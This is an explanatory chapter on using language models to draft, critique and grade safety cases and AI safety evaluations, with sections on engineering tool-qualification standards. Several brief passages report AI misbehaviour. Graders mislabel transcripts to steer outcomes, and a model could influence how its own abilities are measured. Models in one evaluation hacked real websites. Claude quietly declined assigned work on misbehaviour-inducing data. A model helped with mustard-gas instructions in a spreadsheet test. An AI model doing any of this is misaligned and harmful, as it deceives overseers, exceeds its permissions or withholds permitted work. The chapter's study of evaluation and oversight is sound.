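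## Safety cases drafted and reviewed by AI

An engineer who has found every hazard in the two-pump system still has to convince other people that the design deals with them. That is the job of the safety case, which links its claims to evidence through arguments and states the *assumptions* on which the reasoning depends. The argument can be wrong even if the hazard list is complete and every test result is accurate. Here is a very short safety case:

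- Claim: The plant keeps its cooling flow if any single component fails.
- Argument: The plant has two pumps, and either can provide the full flow by itself.
- Evidence: In tests, each pump delivered the full flow for 24 hours with the other switched off.
- Assumption: The plant never needs more flow than each pump delivered in the tests.

All four sentences are clear, and the last three may well be true. But the tests show only that one pump is enough, because the electrical supply was working throughout. If the supply fails, both pumps stop and the claim is false. A program that checks whether every claim has an argument and every argument has evidence would find nothing wrong.

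Real safety cases are much longer. One for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with rectangles for claims, parallelograms for arguments and circles for evidence. A safety case is one kind of *assurance case*, a term that also covers arguments about security or reliability.

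### Filling in a pattern or searching the documents

A language model can generate a safety case from a *pattern*, an outline taken from earlier cases with blanks for the system, its hazards and the evidence. The model fills in the blanks from project data. Yu and colleagues describe work by Odu and others that did this with two versions of GPT-4 and led to an online tool, *SmartGSN* (2024).

A good pattern can prevent some mistakes. If it requires separate evidence for each component that could fail, the two-pump case needs an entry for the supply, and the pump tests clearly don't belong there. But the supply would still get no entry if the hazard analysis left it out.

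The other way is to have a model search the project's documents for evidence. Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, tested this on a wildfire monitor made by Catalink. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to show that products with digital elements are secure. Catalink may assess this product itself, but small companies often have no one who knows which of their documents count as evidence.

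The model receives one legal requirement and a short product description. It writes a search query, reads the retrieved passages, and refines the query until it judges that it has enough. It then writes a tree of claims, arguments and evidence.

### What the tests measured

Most early studies used OpenAI's GPT models. Graydon and Lehman reviewed 14 works for NASA in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025). Eight of these works tested how well the models performed. Some tests were quizzes about notation, with answers available in online manuals. Others required models to reproduce parts of published arguments, which the models might have seen in training. The examples were small academic ones that left out much of what real certification requires. Graydon and Lehman found no evidence that the models' abilities generalise to full safety arguments in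 any industry.

The wildfire monitor was a better test in one respect, because the model worked from a company's private documents. The model wrote 70 assurance cases for seven legal requirements. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in them, 307 (86 per cent) had a link to a source. Ikhwantri and colleagues suggest that the other 49 point to gaps in the company's documentation, which would be useful to know about before an audit. For some of the 49, the search may instead have missed the source document, or the model may have made up the evidence.

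The researchers state that the 86 per cent measures whether evidence is traceable, not whether it is correct, so the pump tests would count as fully traceable.

To check the reasoning itself, the researchers trained a small language model to judge whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. It was right on 88 per cent of 24 pairs taken from an independent auditor's records. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 69 to 96 per cent.

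The training examples are a bigger problem. Every link the drafting model had made between evidence and a claim counted as good support, while evidence paired with an unrelated claim counted as no support. If a draft had contained the two-pump argument, the checker would have learned that the pump tests support the claim. Such training teaches a checker to recognise irrelevant evidence, but not relevant evidence that is insufficient to support the claim.

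Catalink's product owner, who co-wrote the paper, then examined a sample of the checker's predictions and judged only 42 per cent of them technically correct. The sample was tiny, apparently about a dozen, and "unsure" was a possible answer. Still, the figure is far below 88 per cent, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, also warn that generated arguments can look structurally valid but lack logical coherence or omit critical links to evidence.

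In a review of 90 papers, Gangopadhyay and colleagues found 14 that dealt with assurance cases or objections to them, and nine of those relied mainly on prompting. For medical devices, they propose that software store each generated statement with its sources, its assumptions and a record of the expert's decision. This would make it easier to see why someone accepted a claim about an infusion pump, for example. They have planned an evaluation that would count unsupported claims and measure review effort, but have not reported any results.

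One argument for generating safety cases with AI is that people write them badly. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, expects that engineers who now have to justify using AI may one day have to justify not using it. Graydon and Lehman reply that human error alone doesn't show that automation would do better. Supervising a draft is a different task from writing one, and nobody knows how well people do it. Graydon and Lehman also doubt that automation would save much, because most of the work is thinking rather than typing.

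### Models that look for objections

AI may be more useful for criticizing safety cases than for writing them, because an engineer can check each objection against the system. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt part of an argument a *defeater*. In the two-pump case, a good defeater would be that both pumps stop if their shared supply fails.

In one early test, a model fully matched more than half of the defeaters people found for 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider. But Graydon and Lehman point out that published defeaters sometimes include power failures and other events that a hazard analysis should already cover. They ask whether the search for defeaters adds anything to that analysis, and whether a printed checklist of common defeaters might work as well.

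It is also hard to say which objections are good. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) studied 171 AI-generated objections to the safety arguments for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the collider's protection system. One objection was that the collider's argument relied entirely on one system to detect stray particles. Two safety experts had scored each objection on what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered.

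The researchers measured the experts' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. At the lowest value, the experts gave the same score to 42 of 75 objections, about as many as chance would produce. Kappa exaggerates the disagreement here because each expert gave the top score to at least two-thirds of the objections. Still, they often disagreed about which ones deserved less.

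Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program on the objections that the experts had scored alike. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.84. This kind of assessment is only consistent, although the researchers call it objective. The program relies on an objection's wording, its place in the argument and its similarity to the rest of the text, none of which shows whether the flaw exists in the car.

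### Models that score a finished case

Yu and colleagues had four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, review four assurance cases written by people. Each model reviewed each case against four criteria from the GSN standard, using three kinds of prompt and five runs per prompt, for a total of 960 reviews. One of the researchers rated every review for usefulness, from 1 (totally useful) to 5 (not useful). The table shows the average ratings for two of the criteria when the prompt contained step-by-step instructions but no example.

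| Model | Checking the form of the argument | Criticising its substance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.55 | 2.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.85 | 3.20 |
| GPT-4o | 2.15 | 3.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.20 | 3.55 |

Every model was more useful for form than for substance, although substance matters more for safety. The ratings are one person's judgement, and newer models may well do better.

One of the four cases concerned an infusion pump and claimed, without any evidence, that the design guarded against giving a patient too much of a drug. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the missing evidence and suggested adding test results. Gemini flagged it too, but wrongly reported that the claim about giving too little also lacked evidence. The two claims had the same label in the document, which probably caused the error.

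All four models sometimes missed unsupported claims and sometimes reported problems that did not exist. They also raised issues about supporting documents they had not been given. The lack of these documents is a serious limitation, because a reviewer who sees only the argument cannot tell whether a cited test report contains the evidence it is cited for.

### When the author and the reviewer are both models

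A project might use one model to write a safety case and another to approve it. How much the approval is worth depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose a draft contains 1,000 steps of reasoning, 100 of them unsound, and the reviewing model never rejects a sound step:

| | Unsound steps missed | Steps approved | Unsound share of approved steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with mostly different blind spots | 20 | 920 | 2.2% |
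| Reviewer with mostly the same blind spots | 80 | 980 | 8.2% |

The second reviewer agrees with the author on 98 per cent of the steps and the first on 92 per cent, yet the second leaves four times as many errors. A high rate of agreement is therefore not a good sign in itself.

Models from different companies can still miss the same problems. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the models' scores for the same case agreed only about as much as chance would predict, yet all of the models overlooked some unsupported claims. Two reviewers could score a case 2 and 4, for example, and both miss a problem with the electrical supply.

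The wildfire study used a second model as a judge to guard against bias in the product owner's ratings. The judge and the model that wrote the drafts were both Alibaba's Qwen models. In one setting, the judge accepted 11 per cent of the checker's predictions as technically correct, while the product owner accepted 50 per cent. At least one of them was therefore unreliable, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

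An AI reviewer's objections are more useful than its approval because an engineer can verify them. For example, if the reviewer objects that two pumps share a power supply, the engineer can check the wiring diagram. The engineer learns little from an approval without knowing how often the reviewer misses such flaws.

### The Nimrod safety case

People can produce false assurance without AI. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, written between 2001 and 2005. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

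*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, gave the impression that the work was complete, although it had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft, number H73, was in both groups.

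The executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, also criticises those who should have checked the work. The defence ministry's project team did not read the reports carefully, and later classified H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

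A simple program could have helped with part of this by counting open hazards and preventing a safety case from being marked complete while any remained. But once the project team had classified H73 as tolerable, the record would have looked complete and the program would not have flagged it. Someone still had to know that fuel could reach the hot pipe and take that risk seriously.

Haddon-Cave later described the wider problem as "paper safety". In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), he complained about long documents by outside consultants who had sometimes never seen the aircraft, and about GSN diagrams several yards long. Such cases were written to show that a system was safe rather than to look for reasons it might not be. Few engineers and crew at the Nimrod's home base knew that its safety case existed.

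Language models could make several of these faults worse, since they can produce long documents with little effort and also lack hands-on experience of the aircraft. Prompting a model to argue that a plant is safe also invites the one-sidedness that Haddon-Cave criticised. He still considers safety cases invaluable, provided that they are short and the people who operate and maintain the system help to write them.

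### Safety cases for AI systems

Researchers now propose safety cases for advanced AI models themselves. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the traditional approach fits these models badly. Engineers specify what a pump should do before they build it, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. There may also be no correct answers to test against, so a developer may argue only that the model is no worse than the people or software it replaces. That argument is weak if nobody has established that those people or that software were safe.

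One kind of argument, for which Goemans and others have published a template, is that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A simplified example might run as follows:

- Claim: The model cannot help an unskilled person break into a power company's network.
- Argument: Breaking in requires finding a software flaw and writing code to exploit it.
- Evidence: The model solved 3 of 50 test tasks of this kind, below the limit of 5.
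- Assumption: The tasks are no harder than the real work.

Parts of the safety case could update automatically. Lee and colleagues describe a "builder" that would add new test and monitoring results to the safety case whenever the system changes. A "validator", used by a government body or an independent assessor, would check whether the case was complete and its evidence authentic, and a "registry" would store the approved versions. In the example, software could rerun the 50 tasks on every new version of the model and withdraw the claim if the score rose above 5.

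Automatic retesting would be especially useful for products built on another company's model, because their owners may not know when the model changes. Language models might also help find which parts of an assurance case an update affects, a use that Viger, Murphy and colleagues discuss in *Supporting Change Impact Assessment with LLMs*. Gangopadhyay and colleagues would require an expert to approve the affected parts again.

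However, an automatic update that follows recorded links will miss any dependence that nobody recorded. For example, if a safety case cited only the pump tests, the update would not change it even if engineers merged two separate supplies.

The AI example has a similar weakness. An attacker could trick an employee into revealing a password without exploiting a software flaw or writing any code. The model could help with such a break-in while its score stayed at 3 out of 50, and the software would keep renewing the claim. A person has to notice that the argument leaves out this route. People also have to justify the limit of 5, and decide whether the tests, which AI may have helped to write, are hard enough to be informative and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

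## AI systems that help write their own safety evaluations

A result such as "3 of 50 tasks solved" comes from a *safety evaluation*, a set of tests that measures how often an AI model does something dangerous or dishonest. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model goes along with engineers who are wrong about safety. The work has five steps:

1. Choose the behaviour, here agreeing with a mistaken safety claim.
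2. Write test cases. In one, a user uploads the wiring diagram of the two-pump plant and asks the model to confirm that no single failure can stop the cooling.
3. Run the tests and record the model's replies.
4. Grade each reply from 1 to 10 for how far the model goes along with the mistake.
5. Summarise the grades, for example by reporting that 12 per cent of replies scored 7 or more.

AI models now do much of the work in steps 2 to 5 and sometimes help with step 1. The model doing this work may be an older version of the one being tested, or even the same model.

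### From test questions to automated auditors

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues had language models write 154 sets of test questions. Each question had a label showing which answer would reveal the behaviour being tested, and crowd workers agreed with 90 to 100 per cent of the labels. This was a sensible check for bad questions, but reviewing questions one at a time cannot show which ones are missing.

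Newer tools hold whole conversations with the models they test. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released one called Petri in October 2025. According to Anthropic, a researcher writes a short "seed instruction" about what to investigate. An *auditor* model then talks to the model under test in a simulated setting, a *judge* model scores the conversation, and Petri picks out the most worrying transcripts for people to read. The first trial used 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* mentions a collaboration with OpenAI that also used it.

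Bloom, a companion tool to Petri, needs less human input. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages, all run by AI. A model studies a researcher's description of a behaviour, invents scenarios that might bring it out, plays the user in each scenario, and grades the results. Another model then writes a report on the whole set. The researchers recommend Petri for discovering unexpected behaviour and Bloom for measuring how common a known behaviour is.

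Developers use such tools mainly because people could not produce as many tests. For Bloom's release, the researchers tested 16 models on four behaviours, with three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of model and behaviour, or 19,200 conversations in total. They designed and generated the tests in only a few days. One person spending ten minutes on each conversation would need 80 working weeks to read them all. New tests are also useful because old ones lose their value when they leak into training data.

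### How Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report published with the model in February, describes who did what in its main behavioural audit:

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choose behaviours and situations | Researchers, who wrote about 770 seed instructions |
| Write and run the conversations | A version of Claude Opus 4.5 without the usual safeguards, which played users and simulated tools |
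| Grade them | A similar version of Claude, on more than 20 qualities such as deception and flattery |
| Summarise | Anthropic, by averaging the scores from about 2,400 investigations |

(One caption in the card gives the grader as Opus 4.5 and another as Opus 4.)

In two further audits, a model also chose what to test. Twenty auditors worked at once, then a model read their findings and proposed twenty new directions. This cycle repeated about fifty times. One audit added to the evidence that Opus 4.6 reliably refused plain requests for help with making controlled drugs, but occasionally complied when the same request looked like an advanced exam question.

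Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training. Sonnet summarised the transcripts and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. If a summary left out an incident, the rating could not reflect it.

Anthropic staff also used Opus 4.6 "extensively" to debug the software that ran its own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with harmful goals could use such access to influence the measurement of its abilities. The company considers this risk small for Opus 4.6 because it believes its training methods are unlikely to produce such goals and because it found no evidence of them. The second reason is partly circular, since some of the tests for such goals presumably ran on software the model had helped to debug. But Anthropic also had evidence from staff who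 had used the model, from studies of its internal workings, and from outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute.

An innocent mistake seems more likely than sabotage, and Anthropic warns that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Suppose 48 of the 2,400 investigations show the model deceiving a user, and 30 of those transcripts are so long that the grading program crashes. The model fixes the crash by giving every unreadable transcript the lowest score. The reported rate of deception is then 0.75 per cent instead of 2 per cent, and the program runs without an error message. Tetteh and colleagues' hazard analysis tool did something similar when it recorded "not applicable" for answers it could not read.

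### How closely AI graders agree with people

To check Bloom's judge, Gupta and colleagues graded 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and had 11 models grade the same ones. They compared each model's grades with the human grades using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two graders put the transcripts in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

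This is good agreement, but with only 40 transcripts, the true figure for Opus 4.1 could be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93. The researchers refined the judge's instructions by studying the two Claude models' mistakes, and they acknowledge that this probably gave those models an advantage.

A high correlation also doesn't rule out a lenient grader. If people score five conversations 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9, and the model scores them 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, the rank correlation is 1. But Bloom counts a behaviour as present at 7 or above, so people would find it in two conversations and the model in only one. Gupta and colleagues partly dealt with this by sorting the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 agreed with people best at the two extremes, and the few large disagreements showed no consistent pattern.

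When models graded the same 50 transcripts five times, the Claude models almost never changed a score, while GPT-5 often did. That makes Claude's results easier to reproduce, but consistent scores can still be wrong if the grader repeats the same mistake.

The researchers also tested the whole process on ten models, each instructed to behave in a different odd way. They hid these instructions from the models running and grading the test. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten from ordinary models. The exception was the model instructed to promote itself, which the ordinary model turned out to do just as much. However, Bloom was given the behaviour to look for, whereas the worst omissions in a hazard analysis are hazards nobody has thought of.

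Anthropic trained models to sabotage its work and then audited them with its automated system. The system identified them with a human reviewer's help, but scores alone did not distinguish some of the dangerous models from ones that were merely unreliable.

The result can also depend on which model runs the test. In one of Gupta and colleagues' comparisons, altered and ordinary models differed by about six points when most models ran the conversations, but by only one point when GPT-5 did. A developer who used only GPT-5 would have concluded that the behaviour barely existed. The model that writes the scenarios also affects the test. For a test of political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning questions than any other model.

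### Disclosures since the Opus 4.6 card

Older Claude models have continued to grade newer ones. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a page in an online summary of Anthropic's system cards, lists Opus 4.6 as a grader and transcript reviewer in the April tests of its successor, Claude Mythos Preview.

In August, Anthropic published Claude's review of the company's risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company let a copy of Claude Mythos 5 read internal messages, documents and code, and had it check the draft against them for distortions, omissions and excessive redactions. Claude finished in 24 minutes, declared its conflict of interest, and called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful.

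The review also called one part of the report "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Claude also objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not revise the report to address them fully, citing lack of time.

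This is a good use of a language model. Claude could compare the draft with records from a different source, which outside readers could not do because they had no access to the company's messages. But a problem that nobody at the company had noticed would be missing from both the draft and the records.

According to the same report, some 50,000 people, most of them contractors, used Claude models for eleven months without the usual filters against biological weapons. They generated about 133 million exchanges. Claude Sonnet 5 screened every message these people sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

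No team could have read all 133 million exchanges, so the realistic alternative to using Sonnet 5 was a much smaller search. But the conclusion depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right transcripts, and reading only the flagged transcripts cannot reveal any that it missed.

Automated audits do not always change a company's view of the risk. In June, Anthropic reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of an earlier model. Two months later, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In its September system card, Anthropic attributed the change to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The two ratings do not contradict each other, because they measure different things.

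The practice continues in the newest card, from November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) lists an automated behavioural audit and tests by the UK AI Security Institute among the card's contents. These documents describe one company's methods, and OpenAI and Google may divide the work between people and AI differently.

### What outside reviewers said

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz reported fellow commentator Peter Wildeford's concern that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models had done so much of the evaluation themselves, and added that there had been too little time for testing. In the second part of the review, Mowshowitz supported the decision to release the model but warned that Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for a later model.

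METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that rated the catastrophic risk from AI-automated research as very low. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. One problem it identified was a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

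The Opus 4.6 system card helps explain why Anthropic relied on evidence from people, such as the survey. The model had reached most of the thresholds on the automated research tests, so the tests could no longer show that its abilities were limited. Anthropic turned to general impressions and the opinions of 16 employees. Replacing an automated test with human judgement therefore does not always make an evaluation stronger.

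Another difference is that METR asked whether the evidence supported the conclusion, while Anthropic asked Claude in August whether the draft matched what the company knew. A report can match what the company knew and still draw too strong a conclusion from it.

The August report bases its argument that the risk is low partly on an examination of eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the list plausible but objects to treating their absence as evidence that nothing else will go wrong. Engineers face the same problem after dealing with every row of an FMEA.

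Mowshowitz also describes failures that went unnoticed at first. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. In another case, staff asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that make models misbehave. Claude improved existing kinds but was unwilling to invent new ones, and staff found out three days later, when someone read its notebook. A model that skips one kind of test without saying so while writing an evaluation would leave a similar gap.

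### Compared with a generated hazard analysis

A large set of tests can omit a whole category, just as an FMEA can omit the electrical supply. The main audit of Opus 4.6 used text conversations. In a small pilot, Anthropic also gave the auditor a simulated desktop with a spreadsheet program. There, Opus 4.6 helped with kinds of misuse that it had rarely or never helped with in text, and in one case it entered instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet. Thousands more text conversations would probably not have revealed this weakness. Opus 4.5 gave similar results, so the weakness was not new.

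Outside testing helps less if the testers use the same scenarios as the developer. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios to the public tool and mentions that the UK AI Security Institute has used Petri. A shared tool makes results easier to compare, but testers who rely only on its built-in scenarios will miss problems those scenarios don't cover.

The model under test and its grader can also share blind spots. If neither recognizes that losing one electrical supply can stop both pumps, the model will describe the plant as safe and the grader will mark the reply as accurate. A program that generates fault trees from a pump model is not similar to the pumps in this way.

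Anthropic has tested whether Claude graders favour transcripts when told that Claude wrote them. According to *Section 4b*, another page of the online summary, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview favoured them by less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. The newer models' results are reassuring about favouritism, but an impartial grader can still miss a mistake it would have made itself.

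AI graders, unlike fault-tree programs, may also give wrong results because they have aims of their own. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, some models mislabelled transcripts to influence what would happen later.

Using graders from several companies reduces these problems. For its comparison with other developers' models, Anthropic averaged the scores given by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. But an average can hide a useful disagreement. If one grader detects the mistake about the pumps and gives a 9 while the other two give a 1, the average is 3.7. A person who read every transcript with one very high score would find the mistake.

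Summary scores can also make different dangers look alike. Anthropic describes one model that provides detailed guidance on chemical weapons in a quarter of cases and another that always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party. Both might get a similar middling score for cooperating with misuse. The card therefore also includes charts that show separately how often a behaviour occurs and how serious it is.

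Other errors are invisible in the finished document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview originally included a quotation that actually came from Opus 4.6. The company removed it the next day. Nothing suggests that AI caused the mistake, but a reader would have needed the original transcript to find it.

AI developers have an advantage over most safety engineers because they can test the actual system instead of a description of it. They can repeat a conversation as often as necessary, while an engineer cannot cut the power to a working plant hundreds of times. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, those with very high or very low average scores gave steady results, while those in the middle varied a lot. A single run of a scenario in the middle could therefore mislead a developer by scoring too high or too low. Developers can also keep the transcripts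 and have a better model, or a person, grade them again later.

Anthropic ran each of its roughly 770 seed instructions three times, but repeating a test does not add new situations. A fourth run would make the averages slightly more precise. A few dozen new instructions from people who had not seen the first set would be more likely to reveal something like the spreadsheet problem.

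## Tool approval and ways of reviewing that keep judgement independent

Anthropic chose its own checks on the models that grade its tests, whereas companies that build cars, aircraft and other hazardous systems follow standards when they decide how far to rely on a software tool. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) describes engineers' basic choice between checking a tool's output by hand and using a qualified tool. *Tool qualification* is the procedure by which a standard allows engineers to rely on a tool's output.

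### How engineers rate a tool

Under the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, engineers make two judgements about each use of a tool, which the software supplier Siemens summarises. *Tool impact* is whether the tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one. The rating is TI1 if there is an argument that it could not, and TI2 otherwise. *Tool error detection* is how confident the engineers are that they would prevent or detect a malfunction of the tool. The two ratings together give the *tool confidence level* (TCL):

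| Confidence in preventing or detecting a malfunction | Tool cannot cause or miss an error (TI1) | Tool can cause or miss an error (TI2) |
|---|---|---|
| High (TD1) | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| Medium (TD2) | TCL1 | TCL2 |
| Anything less (TD3) | TCL1 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL2 or TCL3 the company has to qualify it, for example by testing it, evaluating how its supplier developed it, or pointing to successful past use. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes a project that ran a set of test cases to qualify its verification tool. The supplier can provide test reports and other documents, but the company using the tool is responsible for the qualification. The qualification holds only for a specific application.

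Other industries have similar schemes. According to Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?*, the general functional safety standard IEC 61508 divides tools into three classes by their capacity to introduce or detect errors, while DO-330, the aviation standard, has five qualification levels. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) explains that the aviation level depends on how the tool could affect the software's development and on how critical the software is.

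These schemes suit tools that apply fixed rules. A company could give a fault tree generator 50 models with known minimal cut sets and check that it finds them all. A language model is harder to test because its output can vary from run to run, its supplier may replace it with a new version, and nobody has a complete list of hazards to check its output against. Qualification also does not catch errors in the source description, such as an omitted electrical supply.

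### A circular argument for skipping qualification

Suppose a car maker wants a language model to draft FMEAs for its brakes. The model can introduce errors, so its impact rating is TI2. The company points out that an experienced engineer reviews every row, and claims high confidence that the review will catch the model's mistakes. The tool then reaches TCL1 and needs no qualification. Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* confirms that a tool can reach this level because the user's existing processes are very likely to detect its errors.

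The company's confidence in the review probably comes from years of checking FMEAs that people wrote. But a reviewer may check a machine's draft less thoroughly, especially after months of good output. If the reviewer misses 60 per cent of the errors in generated tables instead of 20, as in the earlier illustration, three times as many of the tool's errors get through as the company expected. The company would have excused the tool from scrutiny because it relied on the review, which use of the tool had made less effective.

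The standard's approach works well for many other tools. If a compiler makes a mistake, tests of the finished program may reveal it. The tests stay just as strict even if the compiler is usually right, whereas a person reading its output might become less careful.

Siddique also objects that existing qualification schemes deal with output that is correct or incorrect, and a plausible but incomplete hazard list does not count as a malfunction. Siddique therefore proposes qualifying the whole workflow, including the order in which people and the AI do their work. An assessor would ask which arrangement the company used for each analysis, and how many of the failure modes were written by an AI and only lightly edited by people. These are good questions, because two identical FMEA tables can result from very different amounts of thought. However, the assessor would often have to take the company's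 word for who saw the draft and when.

### Giving credit only for measured checks

A company can avoid this circularity by claiming credit only for checks whose detection rate it has measured with the tool in use. Suppose it plants 50 references to non-existent parts in generated FMEAs, and a program that compares each row with the parts list finds all 50. The company then has good evidence that the program would detect this kind of error. If it has never measured how often its engineers notice a missing failure mode, it claims no credit for their review in detecting such omissions. The tool is then at TCL3 for missing failure modes, so the company has to qualify it or find a better check.

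This is a sound reply, but it makes approval more expensive. The company has to repeat the measurements as reviewers' habits change, and it can only measure kinds of error it has thought of.

Tan proposes a similar discipline for AI in engineering generally. For each unit of work, engineers decide whether to use AI, which check its output must pass and what happens if the evidence is insufficient. They may rely on an automatic check only if it exists. A person's recorded approval gives the output authority but does not by itself show that the output is correct.

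Tan tried this on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, divided into 17 units. An AI-written program defining the shape passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses also looked favourable, but Tan had decided beforehand to require evidence that they would stay the same with a finer mesh of elements. There was too little evidence of this, so the stresses went to an engineer for judgement instead of passing automatically. A rule like this might have helped with Sleipner A, whose designers had reduced the number of elements across each wall.

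Tan ran the trial as a single demonstration and does not claim that the wing part is safe. The AI's program passed at once, so the trial also does not show whether the 23 checks would have stopped a bad program. Tan adds that a check can work perfectly and still leave out part of what the engineers need. For example, a program could correctly confirm that a plant has two pumps when the requirement is that no single failure stops both.

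### Rules for AI tools

Standards bodies are working on specific rules. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes risks and methods, including for AI that helps to develop safety functions. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 technical specifications are meant to go further. The British standards body BSI lists their scope as including the use of AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions".

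The specifications do not appear to be finished. Part 1 contains the requirements and Part 3 gives examples. ISO/IEC closed voting and comments on a committee draft of Part 3 on 11 April 2026, and no part appears to have been published since. Siddique cites a committee draft of Part 1 with an annex on AI-based software tools, and criticises it for covering whether people can catch wrong output but not how the output changes the way they search. If the final text keeps that approach, it could repeat the circular argument.

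Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, these people must be able to disregard or override the output and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. The Act requires at least two competent people to verify a result separately only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces.

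These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set them to start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Even then, Article 14 will probably not cover most tools that draft hazard analyses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components of critical infrastructure and products as examples of high-risk AI. Under the 2026 regulation, such a component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and AI meant only for user assistance or automation does not qualify. An AI that switches between the two pumps in an emergency could fall under the rules, but one that helps an engineer write the pumps' FMEA probably would not.

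Awareness is also a weak remedy, since explaining the two kinds of error to Skitka's students reduced only one of them. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen but cannot control how much time a manager allows for the review.

### Stein's five controls

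Companies do not have to wait for new rules to change how they review generated work. Stein recommends five controls for AI-assisted safety reviews in the nuclear industry:

- Independent verification: for safety-significant findings, a qualified reviewer forms an initial assessment before seeing the AI's output.
- Visible uncertainty: the tool displays its assumptions and limits prominently.
- Traceability: every finding links to the requirement, document or fact that supports it.
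- Manual exercises: staff regularly do some reviews without AI.
- Accountability and monitoring: a named person answers for each judgement, and the organisation tracks how carefully people check.

Stein bases these measures on evidence from several industries but has not tested them together. They all take time, so a project has to decide where each is worth the time.

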